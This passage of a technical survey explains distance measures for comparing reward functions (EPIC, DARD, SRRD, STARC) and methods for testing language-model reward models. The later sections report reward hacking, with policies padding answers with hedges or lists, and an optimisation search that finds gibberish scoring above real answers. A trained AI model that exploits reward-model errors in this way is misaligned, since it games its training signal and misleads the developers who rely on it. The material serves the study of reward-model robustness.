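Developers can compare two reward functions without training a policy by computing the reward each function gives for a chosen set of steps. The average difference between these rewards is a poor measure of distance, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Doubling a reward function changes its values but not how it ranks policies. A reward function with values near zero is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite order. A useful measure has to ignore changes that leave the ranking of policies the same. The differences it can detect also depend on which steps it uses.

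### EPIC: removing shaping, then correlating

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced the first such measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The first stage removes potential shaping by converting each reward function R to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)]

E is the average over a random action U and two random states X and Y, drawn independently from the same distribution. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every step out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the change. The average reward for leaving s′ cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

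For example, take Reward A in the training corridor, with the cheese in cell 5 and γ = 0.9, and add the shaping from the earlier table (potentials of 2, 3 and 4 in the middle cells and 0 at the ends). Let X and Y be equally likely to be any of the five cells, and let A give 1 for any step that lands on the cheese, even an impossible one:

| | Step from 3 to 4 | Step from 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 0.60 | −3.00 |
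| Plus 0.9 × average reward for leaving the next cell | −1.96 | 1.64 |
| Minus average reward for leaving the current cell | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| Minus 0.9 × average reward over all pairs of cells | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Canonical value | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The original Reward A gives the same canonical values, −0.2 and 0.8.

The second stage draws steps from a coverage distribution, which the developer chooses, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms on those steps. The EPIC distance is

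D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the canonical forms are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

### What the coverage distribution decides

Suppose the developer compares A with B, which rewards reaching cell 5, on steps taken by an agent that tosses a coin for every move. The agent takes four steps per episode on average, and one step in eight enters cell 5. The distance depends on how often the cheese is in cell 1:

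| Tested episodes with cheese in cell 1 | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| All | −0.14 | 0.76 |

Every row uses the same two reward functions, A and B. An agent that optimises B gets no reward under A whenever the cheese is in cell 1, although a distance of 0.08 might lead a developer to conclude that B is nearly right.

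Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret that takes coverage into account. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the intended reward R, then

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the intended reward. K is a number large enough that, at every moment, neither policy is more than K times as likely to take any step as the coverage distribution is to produce it. The bound holds even in an environment with different dynamics, as long as a finite K exists there.

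If 1% of the tested episodes have the cheese in cell 1 and the cheese is always there in deployment, K must be at least 800. This is because the best policy for B always enters cell 5 on its second step, and only one tested step in 800 is that step with the cheese in cell 1. The bound is then about 9,700 times ‖R‖, though the agent can lose at most 0.9. If no tested episode has the cheese in cell 1, no finite K exists, so the theorem doesn't apply. With coverage fixed, the bound guarantees that regret shrinks to 0 as the distance does, but it is little help in estimating how large the regret could be at a distance of 0.08.

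### How well EPIC predicted training results

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by several methods and measured each one's distance from the true reward, using steps from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. Returns closer to 0 are better:

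| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
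| Fitted to demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, distances measured in the original maze separated the good rewards from the bad ones in both mazes. Two of the four were fitted to demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy alongside the reward. Those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did far worse. The researchers suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the steps the original policies took, but not on the steps a policy takes while learning from scratch.

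The researchers designed Mirage to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The expert almost never goes there, so the distance computed on expert steps was about 0. The mixture sometimes got past the wall and then wandered, so its steps revealed the error.

Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined a random agent to a small square that excluded the goal, the measured distance between the true reward and the reward fitted to labels rose from 0.036 to 0.705, while Mirage still appeared identical to the true reward. They recommend broad coverage of plausible steps and note that any black-box test of a reward is informative only about the steps it includes.

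EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that don't show up in a policy trained in one environment. In a small grid, two rewards called Path and Cliff had the same best policy when every move succeeded, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. When the agent could slip, the best policy for Cliff took a longer route away from the edge. EPIC is also quick to calculate. On a simple task, a low-precision version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies took more than four hours.

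Later work has used EPIC both to evaluate rewards and to train them. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses the distance as a training objective. But a smaller distance does not always mean better results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the distance between repeatedly redesigned rewards and a benchmark's reference reward, using steps taken by competent policies. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark performance was −0.08 on one set of robot tasks and +0.08 on another, though it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 on individual tasks. Redesign improved the trained policies without bringing the rewards closer to the reference. One possible explanation is that an agent can learn the same task from very different rewards. Another is that steps from a competent policy leave out most of what an agent encounters while learning.

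### DARD: keeping close to possible steps

Calculating EPIC's canonical form requires rewards for steps between unrelated states. In the corridor example, the average reward for leaving cell 3 includes a jump from cell 3 to cell 1. This is fine for a reward that a programmer wrote, but a learned reward has never been fitted to such jumps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for that step is likely to be arbitrary, yet it affects the EPIC distance.

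Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), replaces the unrelated states with states that a transition model predicts:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Z) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(Y, U, Z)]

Y is now a state that could follow s, and Z is a state that could follow s′. The distance is again calculated from the correlation between the transformed rewards. The developer needs a transition model, which can be learned from data, and must assume that the environment will work much the same way after deployment.

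Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures in a navigation task with bouncing balls and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. These are the distances from the true reward on steps from a random policy, along with the returns of policies trained on each reward. Policies trained on the true reward itself scored 9.6 with the balls and 82.4 with the arm:

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: return |
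|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on possible steps, noise on impossible ones | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to labels on real steps | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to labels on shuffled steps | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The third row supports their diagnosis. When they trained the reward on shuffled steps like those in EPIC's canonical form, the EPIC distance in the ball task fell from 0.690 to 0.014. For the arm, EPIC placed the reward fitted to comparisons closer to the truth than the one fitted to labels, although the reward fitted to comparisons produced a much worse policy. DARD ranked the two correctly, but the small gap between its distances, 0.050 and 0.064, barely reflects the large gap between the returns, 82 and 33. In the ball task,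 the researchers chose input features that would make the learned rewards go wrong on impossible steps, so those results may overstate how badly EPIC does in general.

DARD can still include impossible steps. Its last term evaluates a step from Y to Z, but Z is a state that follows s′, not necessarily one that can follow Y. For a step from cell 3 to cell 4, Y can be cell 2 and Z can be cell 5, so the formula includes a jump from cell 2 to cell 5. If both directions are equally likely, this jump has a weight of one quarter in the last term's average. A learned reward that wrongly gives the jump 100 would shift the transformed reward for an ordinary step by 22.5.

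Jenner and colleagues raise this objection in *Calculus on MDPs*, and add that DARD's transformation can move a reward into a different equivalence class. Potential shaping adds a separate amount for each of the two states in a step, but DARD's last term depends on both states together. Two rewards that differ only by shaping still have a distance of 0, but the transformed reward may not be a shaped version of the original. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies the same way as the original.

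Jenner and colleagues propose a canonical form that uses only allowed steps. It is the shaped version of the reward in which, for each state, the weighted sum of rewards on steps out of the state equals γ times the weighted sum on steps into it. This version also has the smallest sum of squared rewards under the same weights. The canonical form stays in the original equivalence class, but the developer has to know which steps are allowed.

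### STARC: a distance tied to regret

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes next-state redistribution, so on the slippery floor both can assign a positive distance to Rewards A and D, which rank all policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues define a family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that avoids this. It has three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function that removes both shaping and redistribution.
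2. Normalise the result by dividing it by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

One way to canonicalise a reward is to pick any fixed policy π and calculate

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, Y) − V(s) + γV(Y)]

where Y is the random next state after action a, and V is the value of following π from a given state under R. The result is how much better or worse action a is than what π would do on average.

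Let π toss a coin in the corridor, with the cheese in cell 5, and compare A with Reward C, which also gives 0.8 for reaching cell 1. The canonical values for stepping right are:

| Cell | Reward A | Reward C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.170 | −0.094 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.330 | 0.194 |

Stepping left has the same values with the opposite signs. Under C, stepping right from cell 2 has a negative value because an agent that chooses its later moves by coin toss would do better to take the 0.8 immediately. We divide each list by its Euclidean length and take the straight-line distance between the results, which is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 2. The distance between A and B is 0 in this corridor but 1.93 if the cheese is always in cell 1.

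STARC measures come with an upper and a lower bound on regret. Consider any two policies that R₂ ranks with π₂ at least as high as π₁. A developer who optimises R₂ might replace π₁ with π₂, and the resulting loss under R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for a constant U that does not depend on the two rewards. There is also a positive constant L such that, for at least one such pair of policies,

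J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means that some change that is acceptable under R₂ does substantial harm. Both inequalities cover all policies, whereas the EPIC bound covers only optimal ones. They also compare the loss with the range of achievable values rather than with the size of the reward. This matters for functions like Reward E, whose numbers are large (−99 and 400) even though the values of its best and worst policies on the original floor differ by less than 1.

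The bounds also imply that any two measures satisfying them are within constant factors of each other. Let W be the worst-case loss as a fraction of the range. If d₁ and d₂ both satisfy the bounds, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound. In a 2025 summary also titled *STARC*, Skalse concludes that no other measure can improve on this family without losing some of its desirable properties. Every STARC measure is also within constant factors of the angle between projected rewards that Karwowski and colleagues use.

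However, because the constants depend on the environment, the distance alone may not show how large the worst-case loss is. Suppose the cheese is in cell 1 of the corridor in one episode in a million and in cell 5 otherwise. With the canonical form above, the distance between A and B is 1.37, the same as if the cheese were in cell 1 half the time. Yet in the first case the worst-case loss is at most 0.0002% of the range. The lower bound still holds, but only because L is tiny in that environment.

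Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also compared how well 223 measures correlated with regret across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure that normalised rewards and measured distance in the same way. Another choice of norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while a bad choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

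Estimates are less reliable in large environments. In the robot-arm task, the same group estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, and 1.71 between the reward and its exact opposite. The true distances are 0 and 2. The estimates put the tested rewards in the expected order, but a developer could not use them to decide whether a reward was close enough to be safe.

### Comparing rewards from a small sample of steps

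In practice, a dataset may contain only a small fraction of all steps. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can take fewer than 400 different steps. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC's standard estimate no longer cancels shaping when the missing steps have no known reward, because it adds up only the available rewards but still divides by the number there would be if none were missing. In an example with eight states, they shaped a simple reward with random potentials 1,000 times and calculated the canonical value of one step each time. With all steps available, the value never changed. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

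Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) bases the averages on the steps the sample contains:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S₁) − R(s, U, S₂) − γR(S₃, U, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, U, S₅) − γR(S₂, U, S₆) + γR(S₃, U, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, U, S₅)]

S₁ contains states that follow s′, and S₂ contains non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ contains states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains states that follow those in S₂. The first three averages remove the potentials of s and s′ but leave those of S₁ to S₄, which the last four averages cancel. Only the last two averages pair states that need not follow each other. Each of these two still includes some pairs that do, so the sample is likely to contain at least some of the steps required to compute it.

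Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the relative shaping error that remains when steps are missing, assuming that the sample covers the ordinary forward steps well. If r is the largest potential divided by the largest reward, the limits are r/3 for SRRD, 2r/3 for DARD and r for EPIC. However, the definition of relative error divides by the number of terms in each formula, eight for SRRD and four for the others. Without this division, SRRD and DARD have the same limit, so the experiments are better evidence than these limits that SRRD improves on DARD.

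In the first experiment, the researchers took a reward and a shaped copy, sampled steps from each with a random policy, and checked whether the measured distance was close to 0. They used a 20 × 20 grid and a version of the bouncing-balls task, with shaping up to five times as large as the reward. SRRD approached 0 with fewer samples than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% however many episodes they ran, and EPIC did almost as badly as not correcting for shaping.

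The second experiment tested whether a distance could identify which agent a reward came from. A classifier gave each reward the most common label among its nearest neighbours. The researchers tried seven settings, including video games, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four sources of rewards in each. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct labels:

| Setting and source of reward | No correction for shaping | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
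|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, written by hand | 69.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| StarCraft II, game score | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| Drone combat, preference-based inverse learning | 52.5 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 78.3 |
| Hospital records, adversarial inverse learning | 56.5 | 60.7 | 57.6 | 63.3 |
| Bouncing balls, maximum-entropy inverse learning | 39.7 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 49.9 |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations. It was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The advantage was most consistent for hand-written rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped. The experiments tested how well each method groups rewards by agent, but not how well it predicts how much harm a reward would do if a policy optimised it.

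Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their comparisons because the canonical forms that did best in the STARC experiments require a value function, and estimating one can take about as much computation as training a policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues consider the estimation practical because the policy stays fixed and the developer only needs to sample from the environment.

### Nearby cases and distant ones

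A measure that stays close to the data avoids meaningless values, but it can't detect disagreements elsewhere. With data from the training corridor, DARD and SRRD both give a distance of 0 between A and B. Wulfe and colleagues describe a more serious version of the problem. A transition model learned from ordinary driving may never predict a collision, so DARD may give a distance of 0 between two rewards that differ only on collisions. DARD would still detect the difference if the dataset contained collisions.

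Staying too close to the data can also magnify noise. In the point maze from the EPIC experiments, each time step is so short that all the moves available from a position earn almost the same reward, so DARD mostly compares small errors. For a reward fitted to labels, DARD gave a distance of 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 0.016 and EPIC's to 0.006.

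A wide measure can find disagreements far from training, but a large distance may mean that the learned reward is wrong about something the agent could encounter, such as cheese in cell 1, or only about something that cannot happen, such as a jump from cell 2 to cell 5. EPIC counts both kinds of error. The developer can tell them apart by choosing test steps that are unfamiliar but possible, which requires some idea of how deployment will differ from training.

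The developer also needs to know the intended reward for those steps. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distance measures when a dataset includes the true rewards. When it doesn't, Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. But if every method used data from the training corridor, they could all have learned B. Another suggestion is to obtain one good stand-in for the true reward and reuse it. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, then a learned reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. To detect B this way, someone would have to label steps with the cheese away from cell 5.

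## Testing a learned reward model on held-out, altered and new cases

Developers who train language models rarely have a trusted reward function to compare theirs against. They know the intended reward only through people's judgments of particular answers, so they test a reward model (a neural network trained to score text) on cases where they know what the result should be, or at least how two results should relate. Some of these cases come from the same source as the training data, and others differ greatly from it.

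### Held-out comparisons

In the test closest to training, researchers hold back some of the human comparisons and fit the model to the rest. Accuracy is the share of held-back pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. High accuracy shows that the model has learned a pattern that carries over to new pairs from the same source. But accuracy on these pairs can't distinguish between reward functions that fit the source equally well, such as Rewards A and B in the training corridor.

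Accuracy on ordinary human judgments is often modest. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten language models on Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot replies. The models scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a score does not necessarily mean that a reward model is bad, because under the Bradley-Terry model even the intended reward would get about a quarter of pairs wrong if the two replies in each pair differed by 1 in reward. Giving the models four simple facts about each reply (its length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request and how similar it was to the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. A model can thus gain accuracy from features that correlate with good answers in the data, and accuracy alone does not show whether it is relying on those features or recognising good answers.

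Benchmarks use pairs with a clearer right answer. On the first version of RewardBench, the best models agree with 94% of the labels, according to Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Discretizing Reward Models*. Its successor, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced, is harder, and models score about 20 points lower on average. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it and two other common benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items, most of which require picking the best of four answers. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three better and three worse answers, and tests whether length and formatting distract a model from small differences in content. JudgeBench has 620 pairs in which one answer is factually or logically more correct. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports these scores, among others:

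| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The first two models rank in opposite order on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, so a single benchmark is a weak basis for choosing between them. Still, the published version of *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026), which built the benchmark around new human prompts, reports that its scores correlate highly with how useful a reward model is for selecting answers and for reinforcement learning. Because that correlation is across models, it does not show how a particular model will score answers unlike those in the benchmark.

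### Answers that are equally good

Most benchmark items assume that one answer is better than the others. Many questions have several equally good answers, and Viswanathan and colleagues argue that reward models rank these more or less arbitrarily. They replace accuracy with two measures, which treat scores as tied if they differ by no more than a tolerance ε:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

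specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

In one of their examples, the prompt is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Six players won a singles or doubles title that year, so there are six correct answers. A leading reward model, Skywork V1, scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won no title there, scored −18.8. With ε = 3, the model still separated 10 of the 12 pairs of a right and a wrong name.

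A reward model can have high discriminative ability and low specificity. Suppose each step in true quality adds s to the score, and every answer also gets an arbitrary bonus or penalty of up to s/2. Better answers then always score higher than worse ones. If these adjustments are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, and ε is measured in units of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels of quality is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% and specificity is 19%.

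Viswanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in four published reward models. They used the part of RewardBench 2 that includes several correct answers per question, which makes up only a sixteenth of the benchmark's overall score. The tolerance was 10% of the spread of scores for each question:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
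| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

The test treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad. Some may be worse than others, so part of the measured oversensitivity could be justified.

A learned reward that ranks equally good answers arbitrarily is hackable in the sense of Skalse, Howe and colleagues once policies can act randomly. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the learned reward is 0.6 for a plain right answer, 1.4 for a right answer full of cautious phrases, and 0 for a wrong answer. A policy that always gives the plain right answer has an average learned reward of 0.6 and an average intended reward of 1. A policy that uses cautious phrases and is wrong 20% of the time has a higher average learned reward, 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, but a lower average intended reward, 0.8. If caution is easier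 to learn than correctness, training may move towards the second policy.

Viswanathan and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained reward models on pairs of answers, 80% of which differed in whether the answer followed the instructions and 20% only in hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on these rewards first became better at the task, then filled their answers with hedges and got worse at it. To address this, the researchers randomly switch off parts of the network and measure how much each answer's score varies. They then group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart given that variation, and give every answer in a group the same reward. In the example above, this would ideally give both kinds of right answer the same reward and remove the incentive to hedge.

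Across 24 comparisons on ordinary training tasks, grouping improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 and made no significant difference in the other 14. However, each comparison used only three runs. In one, the average score on maths problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed, but this did not count as a significant loss because the runs varied so much. Grouping also reduces discriminative ability, which fell to 82.6% for GRM while specificity rose to 78.5%.

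### Rewordings that should change nothing

Developers can extend a test set without collecting new judgments by altering inputs in ways that should not affect which answer is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to the first RewardBench and tested ten of its top-ranked reward models. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were meant to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code and "good" after every line of faulty code.

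All kinds of model lost accuracy on the altered items, in some cases falling below chance. In every maths item of the benchmark, the final answer appears in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had come from the format. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

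Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an extra penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of it. This also helped with changes that were nothing like paraphrases:

| Test items | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
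| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and maths | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

A developer who looked only at the original items would reject the more robust model, which scores lower on all four. When each model picked the best of 64 answers, the more robust model's picks also won more often, in up to 59% of comparisons, though the judge was a language model rather than people.

A reward model can pass a rewording test and still give wrong scores, because the test only shows that the scores do not depend on the features the developer thought to vary. For example, a model that consistently scores long answers too high can pass every test that keeps length fixed.

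### Meaningless text with a high score

Rewordings stay close to ordinary text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, instead used reinforcement learning to search for any text that a reward model scores highly, without requiring the text to be meaningful. The search produced strings of unrelated fragments that no reader would mistake for an answer.

One of their targets was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest RM-Bench score in the table above. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 test prompts an average score of 17.5. Two versions of the search produced texts that averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and 97.6% and 100% of these texts, respectively, outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. For a second reward model, built on Qwen, these percentages were 97.9% and 92.9%.

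Random text did not have this effect. It averaged −3.4 with the first model and never outscored GPT-5. A developer who tested the model only on random nonsense would have concluded that it handled nonsense well. Only a tiny fraction of possible texts produce these errors, and optimisation found them because it moves towards high-scoring text.

Zhang and colleagues switched off the penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model. Ordinary training with the penalty might never reach such unreadable text, since the reference model would almost never write it. Their result shows that agreement on readable answers does not limit how wrong the scores can be elsewhere, but it does not show how often ordinary training runs into the problem.

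### Reward models that part company outside the data

When nobody has judged a case, developers can still check whether several reward models agree about it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed why this is informative. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fitted each one to the same human data five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task, and repeated this at three model sizes.

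The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when they were used to optimise a policy's answers. In best-of-n selection, a policy generates n answers and the one with the highest reward score is kept. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time, on both the summaries and a chatbot task. Reinforcement learning against one model reduced the agreement further. So the human comparisons did not fully determine how the models scored optimised answers, and those scores depended partly on the random seed.

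Before combining such models, developers have to remove the otherwise harmless ambiguity discussed earlier, in which one model adds a constant f(x) to its scores for all answers to a prompt x. If they don't, the lowest or median score across the models may only reflect differences in these constants. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by pushing the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

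Averaging five reward models, known as an ensemble, helped. For the largest models, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. A bigger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries. When the researchers instead used a language model not trained on those comparisons as the judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

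Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. In the chatbot task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human-rated data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured quality, and left out numbers when it measured factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the data, but that a policy can move far from this boundary, to a region where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

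### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a precise account of this. Suppose the score from each of J models is the true quality of the answer, plus an error c that all models share, plus an error u of the model's own. If these errors are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement between models = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

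The second line does not include the shared error. With four models and Var(u) = 1, the disagreement is 0.75 whether Var(c) is 0 or 1, but the variance of the error rises from 0.25 when Var(c) is 0 to 1.25 when Var(c) is 1.

They also prove that no other statistic of the scores can recover the shared error. Each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and the model's error, so adding any zero-average function of the answers to the quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. High scores for lists are therefore equally consistent with lists being good and with all the models overrating them. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers, can distinguish the two. Another reward model is a doubtful substitute. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models as measures of quality, the rank correlation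 between them was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

The number of independent models that an ensemble is worth depends on the average correlation ρ between errors:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

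Training shows the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model for maths solutions that four language models from different families, including the model in training, judged correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with more training it fell while the average verdict kept improving. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that this need not happen if the ensemble members' errors have no common bias. The policy's intended reward then approaches the best achievable as the ensemble grows, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of members.

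Developers can also use disagreement as a warning and lower the reward where it is high. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of doing so are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

The cautious reward is close to the average score when β is large and close to the lowest score when β is near 0. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is their variance. Suppose four models score an answer at 3 and a fifth scores it at −2. The average is 2, but with β = 1 the cautious reward is about −0.4. If all five score it at 3, the cautious reward is 3 for every β, even if all five are wrong.

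Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if the variance reflects how wrong the model is likely to be. A standard reward model outputs a single number with no variance, and an estimate of σ² from an ensemble of five has a typical relative error of 71%. Disagreement among the members is therefore good evidence that the data don't determine the reward in a given case, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they do.

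### Training a fresh policy

The most demanding test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. Developers usually evaluate the policy that trained alongside the reward, which may behave well for reasons that the final reward does not preserve. As that policy improved, developers kept updating the reward to match people's comparisons of its latest behaviour. A new policy trains only on the final version, and it starts by doing things that the first policy stopped doing long ago.

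In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues call the first policy the sampler and the new one the relearner. They credit a short 2018 Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues as the forerunner. In their own experiments, they generated comparisons from a known reward so that they could measure the true return of both policies.

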